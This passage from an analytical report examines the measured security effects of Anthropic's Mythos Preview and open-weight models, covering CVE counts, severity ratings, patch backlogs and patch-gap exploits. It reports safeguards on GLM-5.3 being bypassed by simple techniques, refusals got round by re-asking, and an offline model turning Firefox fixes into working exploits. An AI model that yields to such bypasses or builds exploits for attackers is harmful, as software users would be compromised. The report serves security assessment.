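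A second comparison, with 26 large firms from outside China, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel, gives an increase of only about 40 percent. This estimate is statistically significant at the 5 percent level on only one of Mosk's two tests. He had to end the comparison in May because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June. That short window probably explains much of the gap between 40 and 120 percent, because the estimates from the comparison with Chinese firms were also modest in the first two months of access, at roughly 27 and 68 percent above the level two months before access. The comparison with similar firms is still fairer, and it supports a much smaller effect than the headline figure.

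Since 2021, companies in China have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. Differences that existed before the launch do not affect the result, because the method compares changes. A stricter policy after April 2026 would have lowered the Chinese counts and made Mythos Preview look more effective, but Mosk found no sign of one. Chinese companies published 62 of their own flaws a month after the launch, up from 46, and the share published through outside issuers stayed at about three fifths.

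A temporary drop in identifiers from one outside issuer, VulDB, would have made the Glasswing firms' increase look larger from May to July. VulDB publishes many flaws in Chinese products. It issued 172 identifiers for those flaws in April, then 85, 34 and 18 in the next three months, before the number recovered in August. Mosk considers the drop unrelated to Chinese policy.

Early access, by contrast, makes the estimated effect too low. Glasswing firms' disclosures nearly doubled in March, when many of the firms were already using the model, but the main calculation counts March as part of the period before access, which makes the baseline too high.

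The largest uncertainty is which AI model caused the rise. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and Chinese firms could not use that model either. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from February onwards, his estimate of Mythos Preview's effect fell from about 120 to 63 percent, and the February change was 57 percent. Mythos Preview may have caused some of that earlier change, since the period includes March. In the version of the analysis based on counts, nearly all the increase still came after the launch of Mythos Preview.

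This check covers only Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 also came out in April, and Anthropic released two more public models by the end of May. Glasswing firms could use all of these models, while the Chinese firms could use none. At least one Glasswing firm, Palo Alto Networks, used several together. Mosk's main comparison therefore reflects access to Mythos Preview along with every other new American model, and GPT-5.5 may have found some of the flaws that the comparison attributes to Mythos Preview. The 26 large non-Chinese firms could also use the public American models, which is another reason to take the 40 percent estimate seriously.

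### Fixes, researchers and attackers

If AI found flaws faster than people could repair them, companies should have become slower at fixing them. Mosk tested this with 658 flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers. Glasswing firms fixed their flaws no more slowly than other companies did, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributions, which package fixes for their users, still took a median of one day to ship fixes for flaws in Glasswing firms' software.

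Both results cover only flaws that someone had fixed or disclosed. Anthropic wrote in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity flaws in about a month, whereas Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the thirteen firms. A large backlog of unfixed flaws could exist without affecting his measurements.

Independent researchers now had to compete with the firms' own AI-assisted searches. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams credited with finding a flaw in 2024. Compared with researchers who had never worked on Glasswing firms' software, those who had worked only on that software reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese software. They were just as likely to remain active. This suggests that companies without Mythos Preview benefited indirectly,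 because experienced researchers moved to their code.

However, the change per researcher was small. Even researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' software reported only about one fewer flaw in it every two years. Their reports to these firms were already falling slowly during 2025, so part of the decline may be unrelated to Mythos Preview.

Publishing more flaws could have helped attackers, who did not have the model but could read every disclosure. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, but the fall is not statistically significant over three months. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, the fall is significant over three months but not over one. Mosk calls the decline suggestive.

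The share of published vulnerabilities that attackers exploit can fall even if the number they exploit stays the same. If attackers exploit 6 of 400 published flaws, the share is 1.5 percent. If companies publish 800 more that nobody attacks, it drops to 0.5 percent. Something like this seems to have happened, because attackers exploited about 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' newly published vulnerabilities a month both before and after the launch. Mosk therefore found no evidence that attackers used the additional flaws, and none that the firms were finding dangerous flaws before attackers did. The number of zero-days, flaws under attack by the time they became public, did not change measurably either.

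The comparison behind these counts includes only flaws published through May, before most of the surge, and it is imprecise. For exploitation within three months, the 95 percent interval runs from about a third of the earlier number to 1.4 times it. For exploitation within one month, the interval extends to 2.6 times the earlier number, so a doubling remains possible.

Other counts differ on whether attacks increased overall. Google's researchers found 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. That is about two thirds more per month. The security company Rapid7 found a slight fall to 40, while high-severity disclosures doubled, as Cyber Daily reported. Both counts are compatible with Mosk's finding, because he looked for a change at Glasswing firms relative to others, and an increase in attacks on every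 company's software would not show up in that comparison.

### Access, money and staff time

Mosk's comparison resolves part of Epoch's doubt by making it likely that firms with access disclosed more new and serious flaws than they would have without Glasswing. From the graph alone, the spike could have come from an industry-wide increase, a backlog or many minor reports.

Mosk cannot say how many more flaws the firms found per dollar, because he has no figures for what they spent or how many hours their staff worked. In his formula, G_it changes from 0 to 1 when a firm officially gets Mythos Preview, but the firm also got free credits and a strong reason to put more staff on security. β measures the combined effect of all these. It could be 0.784 either because the model found twice as many flaws for the same money or because the firms searched far more with a model no better than Opus 4.6.

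Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos found. Companies usually publish a flaw only once they have a fix, so extra people working on fixes can raise the number of CVEs even if the number of discoveries stays the same.

Mosk's figures on who found the flaws contain evidence for both explanations. Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32, which he considers the most direct evidence that access produced new discoveries. But reports to these firms from individuals with no stated employer also rose, from 11 to 33 a month, accounting for about a quarter of the total increase. Few of these individuals can have had access to Mythos Preview. Their reports rose by about 75 percent relative to the Chinese firms, which suggests that other models or greater interest in these firms' software explain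 a substantial part of the increase.

To separate the model's effect from that of extra spending, Mosk would need to know what each firm spent on AI searches and staff before and after April, and which model found each flaw. A comparison with firms that received the same credits and hired the same staff but had to use Opus 4.6 would be even better.

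## False alarms, severity ratings and unpatched flaws

Staff time also matters when judging the model, because someone has to check each flaw it reports. Epoch AI expected Mythos Preview's practical advantage to come mostly from saving this time, by reporting fewer false positives and better identifying which flaws to fix first.

Suppose a team receives 1,000 reports and needs two hours to check each one. Checking them all takes 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. If 90 percent of the reports are correct, the team confirms 900 real flaws and spends 200 hours on false alarms. If 20 percent are correct, it confirms 200 real flaws and spends 1,600 hours on false alarms. The team would have to check 4,500 reports to confirm 900 real flaws at the lower rate, which would take 9,000 hours.

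A model that finds more flaws does not help a team that already has more reports than it can check. If the number of reports doubled and 20 percent of them were still real flaws, a team with 2,000 hours could still check only 1,000 reports and would still find 200 flaws. If 90 percent were real, the same team would find 900.

### How an exploit confirms a flaw

Cloudflare found that models asked to look for bugs will report some whether or not the code contains any. These reports contain hedges like "possibly" and "could in theory", and they vastly outnumber the solid ones. An engineer has to follow the model's reasoning through the code to dismiss each hedged report.

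A working exploit removes most of this work. If the model suspects that an overlong name will overwrite memory, it can send one to an isolated copy of the software and check whether it does. An engineer can then repeat the test to confirm the result. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, as saying that a report with a real exploit is "basically job done for an engineer". He called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling", but thought Anthropic's were as good as people's and sometimes better.

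An exploit proves that the software misbehaves under the conditions of the test, but an attacker may not be able to create those conditions. Cloudflare therefore checks separately whether an outsider's input could reach the flaw, and considers this the most important stage of its process. A flaw can also be real even when attempts to exploit it fail, as with the Linux kernel flaws that Mythos Preview could not exploit remotely.

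In May, Anthropic reported that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them high-severity or critical, and that Cloudflare's team considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare gave no rate in its own account, but described fewer hedged findings, clearer steps for reproducing them, and less work to decide whether to fix or dismiss each one. Cloudflare had run other models through the same harness, so its opinion is useful evidence that Mythos Preview improved on them.

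But the harness also affects the false-positive rate. Cloudflare sets its harness to over-report so that it misses fewer flaws, then has a second AI agent, with a different prompt and model, try to disprove each finding. Cloudflare also saw more false positives in languages such as C and C++, which let programmers control memory directly.

### Anthropic's scan of open-source software

The largest set of checked reports comes from Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidates, meaning suspected flaws before any review. It rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Experts, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those.

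They confirmed 1,587 (90.6 percent) as real flaws and 1,094 (62.4 percent) as both real and high or critical in severity. The other 493 real flaws were less serious than the model had rated them, and 165 reports were not valid. The model overrated the severity of a real flaw about three times as often as it reported a flaw that did not exist.

These figures exclude the more than 10,000 high-severity and critical flaws that Anthropic's partners found, mostly in their own software. Anthropic gave no true-positive rate for the partners' total, and the 90.6 percent rate cannot be assumed to apply to it.

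The rate may not apply to the rest of the open-source candidates either. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports that Echo, a software supply chain company, warned that the reviewed candidates were probably not a random sample. Anthropic's numbers support this. The model rated 27 percent of all candidates high or critical, but about 92 percent of the candidates people had reviewed had those ratings. Reviewers had seen only about 150 of the nearly 17,000 candidates rated medium or low, so the false-positive rate for medium and low candidates is essentially unknown.

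Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard. These are its counts for flaws of every severity, from Anthropic's May version and Anthropic's November one:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
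| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

The November figures include findings from other Claude models, so they do not measure Mythos Preview alone. They also do not prove that reports became more accurate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives totals of 5,008 findings reviewed and 4,576 valid (91.4 percent) for 26 August. Between then and November, valid findings rose by 1,433, but reviewed findings rose by only 1,368. New reviews alone cannot explain this, so Anthropic must have changed the status of at least 65 older findings or removed them from the count, which accounts for some of the rise to 94.2 percent.

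Some "valid" reports are also not useful to maintainers. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the category includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix. A duplicate report therefore counts as a true positive, even though the maintainer gains nothing from reviewing it.

Pogorelec reports a smaller test in which penetration testers assessed 97 high-severity and critical findings from an early version of OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for open-source projects. One was invalid, 11 were real but duplicates, and 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting. So 99 percent were real, and 88 percent were worth reporting. The test covered 48 projects, and results for a single project can be much worse. The curl project confirmed only five vulnerabilities from the scanner's 45 reports.

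### What the public ledger shows

Garrity, the VulnCheck analyst, argued in September that Anthropic's public records did not support its claims. At the time, Anthropic had 26,153 findings. Its disclosure ledger, the public list of flaws it had reported or planned to report, included 2,736 of them. Garrity counted 202 entries marked fixed and 245 marked withdrawn. He questioned the 91.4 percent true-positive rate because withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumbered fixed ones.

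That comparison does not work. Most of the 26,153 findings were missing from the ledger because nobody had reviewed them, and an unreviewed finding may be true or false. An unfixed flaw may be real but still waiting for a volunteer to repair it. Anthropic marks an entry withdrawn if it retracts the finding, but also if the flaw was already known or if someone edited the details, which creates a new entry. Even if all 245 withdrawn entries had been false alarms, they would have made up only 9 percent of the ledger.

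Anthropic calculates the true-positive rate from findings that people have checked, as it should. The rate's weaknesses are the choice of which findings to review and the broad definition of "valid", and Garrity's ratio of withdrawals to fixes does not address either.

Some of his other criticisms are stronger. Anthropic's dashboard reported 421 patched flaws when the ledger showed 202. By November, the dashboard figure had risen to 629, but the ledger figure had risen only to 217, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure window closes. This could explain part of the gap, but it also means outsiders can't check most of the patches.

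Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Duplicates later proved to be a bigger problem. The November ledger lists 1,654 of its 7,349 entries (23 percent) as duplicates of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic had already sent many of these to maintainers, and it lowered its totals when it discovered the overlap. The number of candidates therefore probably overstates the number of separate flaws, even if nearly all the candidates are real.

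VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and stands to gain from arguing that Anthropic's data is unreliable. But Garrity took his counts from public records, and he called AI tools like Claude incredibly valuable for finding vulnerabilities.

### Severity ratings

Garrity's most damaging evidence is the gap between Claude's severity ratings and maintainers'. Among ledger findings that both had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical and maintainers only 51.3 percent. Maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56 percent of Claude's high and critical ratings (51.3 / 91.5). This comparison is much sounder than the one between withdrawals and fixes because both ratings apply to the same flaws.

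Other comparisons give very different results. In this table, every row covers only real flaws:

| Who gave the second rating | Flaws | Claude: high or critical | Second rating: high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly security firms, May | 1,587 | 100% | 69% |
| Security firms, November | 1,868 | 77% | 76% |
| Maintainers, September | not given | 91.5% | 51.3% |
| Maintainers and independent scorers (Echo) | 27 | 85% | 63% |

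The May figures are a better guide than the November ones to how often a high rating survives review. In the November row, the firms gave the same rating as Claude 88 percent of the time, and they also rated 96 percent of the flaws Claude had called high or critical at one of those two levels. But that row includes only reviewed flaws that Anthropic had put in its ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes reporting high-severity and critical flaws, so a flaw that a firm had downgraded was probably less likely to be included. The May figures include reviewed flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported.

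Even in November, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings. Across all severity levels, they lowered Claude's ratings three times as often as they raised them.

In two of Echo's examples, Mythos Preview missed facts that made a flaw less serious. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a tool for running automated workflows, as critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, or low, because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The model also rated a flaw in the storage software MinIO as critical. An outside firm lowered that to high and MinIO lowered it to medium, because an attacker would need the system's main secret key and could only read data. It is hard to tell from source code alone how people run the software or whom they trust with its keys.

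Maintainers have a stake in the ratings, because a critical flaw reflects badly on their project, but they know these facts better than anyone else. Garrity (2026) complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic did not publish the measurements behind its ratings. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the model misjudged the damage, the difficulty of the attack, or the access an attacker would need.

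Some of the drop from Claude's ratings to the maintainers' would happen with any rater, including a human researcher. If Anthropic selects flaws to report partly because the model rated them highly, it will select more of the model's overestimates than its underestimates.

Epoch AI claimed that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at assessing severity. Testing this would require having the earlier models rate the same flaws and comparing all the ratings with those of maintainers, which none of these comparisons did. Mythos Preview clearly exaggerates severity, but Opus 4.6 may exaggerate it more.

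The model's severity ratings were too high by varying amounts, which makes fixes harder to prioritise. If every rating were exactly one level too high, the worst flaws would still come first. But of the eight flaws in Echo's sample that the model rated critical, only one kept the rating, and at least one dropped to low. A team that followed the model's order would have started with several flaws that could wait.

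Epoch's claim is more convincing for exploits than for severity ratings. When the model chained minor bugs for Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, the exploits helped them set priorities whether or not it had rated each bug correctly. The evidence for fewer false positives is also better than the evidence for ratings. Reviewers confirmed about nine in ten of the findings they checked, and Cloudflare saw an improvement over other models, though nobody has published a false-positive rate for an earlier model on the same code.

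Maintainers can supply some of the missing context. Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes a three-day scan of 230 of the foundation's repositories with Mythos 5 in August. Before the scan, 75 project committees wrote threat models, which state what a project trusts, what it leaves to whoever runs the software, and what it does not try to protect against. Scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because Mythos 5 did not keep rediscovering deliberate design decisions. The foundation reported few false positives but gave no rate. Anthropic donated the computing capacity. The foundation sorted its reports by how people actually use the software, so that volunteers would not spend time on severe flaws in code that nobody reaches.

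### The repair backlog

Maintainers still have to fix the flaws that are accurately reported. In May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high-severity and critical flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. The 97 patches on the dashboard covered flaws of every severity. Anthropic said the number was low because most maintainers were still early in their 90 days, some had probably issued patches without announcing them, and many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

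Anthropic also said such flaws took two weeks to patch on average. This figure can only include flaws that already had a patch, so it leaves out the slowest repairs.

By November, maintainers had patched 12 percent of the reported flaws, up from 6 percent in May. But the number without a known patch had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day over that period. At that pace, patching the rest would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported no more. Some need no patch, though, because they are invalid or outside what the software project tries to protect.

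Checking also fell behind. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years at its current pace to send all 23,019 candidates to maintainers. Over the next five months, Anthropic added more than three new candidates for every one that outside firms reviewed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human review as the bottleneck. OSS Scanner sends reports straight to projects that ask for them, which avoids the bottleneck but leaves the checking to maintainers.

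Companies that repair their own software have moved much faster. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a similar effort inside Anthropic. Mosk found no slowdown in repairs at Glasswing firms. The backlog is therefore strongest as evidence about open-source projects, where outsiders find the flaws and volunteers often have to fix them.

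Waiting to patch flaws has become riskier because other people's models can find them too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, reported that such rediscoveries were increasing. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will cut the usual period before publication from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws, and to 45 for others. It will allow more time for repairs that are hard to deploy, such as those in critical infrastructure.

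Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not published some high-severity and critical flaws whose 90 days had already passed. It gave their maintainers another 30 days before it would publish the reports.

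## Whether the predicted danger arrived

Unpatched flaws do more harm when more attackers can exploit them. In June, Epoch AI forecast that if capabilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, defenders would probably have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

The forecast would be wrong if attackers in general had such a model, software makers and users patched no faster than before, and successful attacks still barely rose. The lack of a rise in attacks before the capabilities had spread is not evidence against the forecast.

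### How quickly the capabilities spread

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 were available to the public by June, but both had filters. Even if a criminal gets past a filter, the company can still watch for misuse, improve the filter and close accounts. But once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can remove its safeguards and run it in private, and the developer cannot recall it. An open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would therefore be the clearest case of wide availability.

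Analysts measure how far open-weight models trail by finding the closed model that each one matches and counting the months between the two releases. In July, AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar estimate using Epoch's Cyber-ECI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) added a newer model in December.

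| Open-weight model | Test | Closed models it matched | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The institute's short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | The institute's short tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber-ECI | the best of early 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new cyber ranges | Mythos 5 | about 5 |

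In the July estimate, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had only caught up with models from before April, so the estimate did not show that anyone could download a model like Mythos Preview. The institute warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Kimi K3's failure to achieve code execution in ExploitBench that month also suggested that open-weight models still lagged behind Mythos Preview.

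However, attackers could already save money. At list prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the institute got round this by asking again. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that security researchers were worried about how cheap and accessible advanced hacking was becoming.

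Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, then published them under a permissive licence, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, but never got past those of the Claude models tested. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in both findings. But CAISI had judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

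Epoch's index does not support the claim that GLM-5.3 had caught up overall. A lag of six to seven months in August put it level with the frontier of January or February, around the release of Opus 4.6 and well before Mythos Preview. Both assessments can be right if GLM-5.3 was unusually good at building exploits, the ability Anthropic emphasised, but weaker at other hacking tasks.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced the model's offensive skills. Even so, the model performed comparably to Mythos 5 on the institute's three new ranges, which have stronger security measures than the old ones, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest range, and Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's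 best model by then.

Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be much weaker at building exploits, as GPT-5.5 was despite its good results on cyber ranges. But by November anyone could download a model with much of the cyber capability that had alarmed people in April. In June, Anthropic had expected other companies to need until at least December.

### The patch gap

Software projects often publish the code of a fix before they ship the version that contains it. The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines.

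Companies often have good reasons to install fixes slowly. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that a hasty update can crash a system and that many updates require downtime. Epoch's forecast depends on AI letting many more attackers exploit the delay.

In June, Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could build exploits from published fixes. From 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built 8 working code-execution exploits on its own. It also built 8 exploits from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The slowest Windows exploit took 5.7 hours, according to Axios. The flaws all became public after the models' training data ended. Anthropic's publicly available models could also build some exploits when the company turned off their safeguards.

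Epoch tried something similar in the autumn with a model that anyone could download. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) set up GLM-5.3 to act like an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. The model worked offline and could use only what was public when each Firefox version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, it built a web page that copied a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, and the visitor only had to load the page. Computing cost about $1,000 per version. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

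Sceptics had complained that Anthropic's April test left out some of Firefox's defences. In a later test, the model had to get past the browser's protections to reach the file, and it did. No provider's safeguards stopped it, but the researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

The $1,000 figure leaves out most of the project's cost. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, or about $17,000 for each of six versions. A criminal group that already knew the attack was possible might need less preparation, and either sum is small compared with what a serious attacker could gain from a browser with 200 million users. But the experiment does not show that a beginner with $1,000 could do the same from scratch.

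The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a previously unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make future attacks harder. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and all failed. The researchers do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because attempts with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

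Firefox and Chrome now ship weekly updates. If fixes became public at a steady rate and each went out with the next weekly update, about five in seven would be public for more than two days before users could get them. GLM-5.3 needed two days at most. The researchers therefore recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, as well as shipping them faster.

This is good evidence for the part of the forecast about patching. An open-weight model can now do in a day or two the work that used to be slow and difficult enough to protect users. It is not evidence that attackers are using models this way. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit the page hosting it, and that serious harm usually takes several more steps. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight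 models help attackers more than defenders overall, though Epoch AI wrote in November that it expected patch-gap attacks to increase.

### Exploited flaws in the first half of 2026

VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 new ones between January and June, 10 percent more than in the previous six months. Published CVEs rose 45 percent over the same period, so attackers exploited a smaller share of them.

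Garrity also found that attackers seemed to be getting faster, with the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. The surge in CVEs may explain part of that drop. If attackers exploit some flaws after ten days and others after a year, a sudden doubling in published flaws would double the quick cases after ten days, but the extra slow cases would take a year to appear. Meanwhile, the median would fall even though no attacker had sped up.

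Other figures in the same report show little sign of a rush. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent.

Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find, or 1.3 percent, which is close to the rate for all flaws. Garrity traced 126 CVEs to Anthropic's findings and knew of attacks on one. At the general rate, attackers would have exploited about two, so a single case is unremarkable. He concluded that AI-assisted discovery and the capabilities of the leading models were overhyped relative to the available evidence, and that their effect so far had been "real but modest".

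That conclusion is reasonable for AI's role in finding flaws, but the 14 cases do not measure how attackers use AI. They would not include an attacker who had a model build an exploit for a flaw that a human found. The list also counts each flaw once, however many victims were attacked through it, whereas Epoch's forecast is about successful attacks. If AI mainly helped criminals attack more organisations through the same flaws, the count could stay level while the damage grew.

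Timing is a bigger problem with using these figures against Epoch. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June and GLM-5.3 in August, so the period they cover ended before attackers could download a model comparable to Mythos Preview. The report is therefore useful mainly as a baseline for later counts.

Other security companies' figures differ widely. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 239 flaws under attack in the first half of the year, about half of VulnCheck's total, and notes that the US government's list had 82. It also reports only 8 percent more disclosures than in the previous period, while VulnCheck reports a 45 percent increase in CVEs. The companies watch different systems and use different standards for what counts, so changes within one list are more informative than comparisons between lists.

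Rapid7's *Nearly Two-Thirds of Vulnerabilities Exploited in Q2 2026 Required No User Interaction* (2026) sounds more alarming. It reported that "newly exploited vulnerabilities" had jumped from 8 to 40 percent in the second quarter, faster than traditional patching could handle. That percentage can rise even if the number of attacks does not, and a Rapid7 count of exploited flaws had fallen slightly. Like VulnCheck and Flashpoint, Rapid7 sells services to companies worried about this threat. Google's count, which ran about two thirds above its 2025 monthly rate through August, is the best numerical evidence of an increase.

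### The critical flaws of August to October

The most serious run of incidents came after the period these reports cover. Several involved GitLab, which many organisations use to store code and build software from it. In August, attackers began exploiting a flaw that let them change or delete public projects without logging in (Arghire, 2026, *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*, SecurityWeek). Another GitLab flaw, which let outsiders read any file on the server, became public in September, and attackers were using it a day later (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*).

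Lambert reports that October was bad enough to be called "Black October". Two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites, became known as PHP2Shell. Details leaked before a fix was available, and the PHP project scheduled emergency updates, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) reports that attackers used the flaws against the control panels of Palo Alto Networks' security products where customers had left those panels reachable from the internet.

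GitLab also had two flaws in October with the maximum severity score of 10, both of which let attackers run code on the server. Accounts of an attack on Alpine Linux, a small version of Linux, disagree about how far the attacker got. *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers exploited one of the flaws against the project's server. *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attempted attack, after which Alpine rebuilt the server. *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) shows that the other flaw was disclosed and fixed, but doesn't report an attack using it.

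Lambert also mentions a suspected theft of billions in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance at the end of the month. He gives it little weight because the industry has a long history of such thefts.

Attackers exploited several critical flaws soon after disclosure, but these incidents do not establish that any of the attackers used AI. Exploitation within a day does not prove AI use, because even in 2025 attackers had exploited 29 percent of the flaws on VulnCheck's list by the day of publication. Good evidence would be an attacker's instructions to a model, or records from the company that ran it. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers leaves no company records, so investigators may never learn how many attacks involved such a model.

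The evidence is clearer that pressure to patch quickly has grown. *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that CISA gave US government agencies three days to fix the September flaw. Garrity describes a new CISA directive that recommends patching within three days in the riskiest cases. Anthropic has shortened its disclosure periods, and both browser makers have moved to weekly updates.

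Installing updates quickly would not have been enough in October. There was no PHP fix to install yet. Alpine Linux had upgraded GitLab, but the flaw remained because it was in a separate installation of Ruby, the programming language GitLab uses. Administrators who installed GitLab's fixes of 12 October had to update again ten days later to fix the second flaw.

### Overstated, averted or delayed

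In early autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April as an open-weight model. In his view, GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and little had changed more than a month after its weights came out. He thought the warnings about open-weight models were testable and would probably prove wrong.

On 30 October, after the wave of disclosures, he largely stood by this but wrote that he was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the industry to be forced into a costly change in how it works with software.

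Lambert's original argument works well against the strongest warnings, such as the one he quotes from Wiblin, who said in April that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Nothing on that scale had visibly followed GLM-5.3's release by the time Lambert wrote. But Epoch had forecast something milder, and a costly rush to patch faster is close to what it described. Lambert's argument also assumes that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos Preview, but Epoch's index suggests it was less capable.

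Glasswing and similar programmes may have averted a real danger by fixing the worst flaws in time. If so, attackers should have had less success against the software that received this help. Mosk found no measurable fall in the number of flaws exploited at Glasswing firms, though his estimate was imprecise. By November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects.

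Firefox is the most telling case because Mozilla's clean-up in April was one of the most thorough of any project, yet a cheaper model still compromised six consecutive versions five months later. The clean-up may have kept out weaker attackers, and Chrome did withstand the same model. But the head start at best delayed the danger, since a downloadable model could still compromise a heavily repaired browser.

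In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in June that the danger had arrived with open-weight models, because attackers could now carry out long, complicated operations without any AI company watching. He predicted a black market in access to such models, like the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords. He also complained that Anthropic's restrictions kept its best model from defenders just as attackers were gaining a good one.

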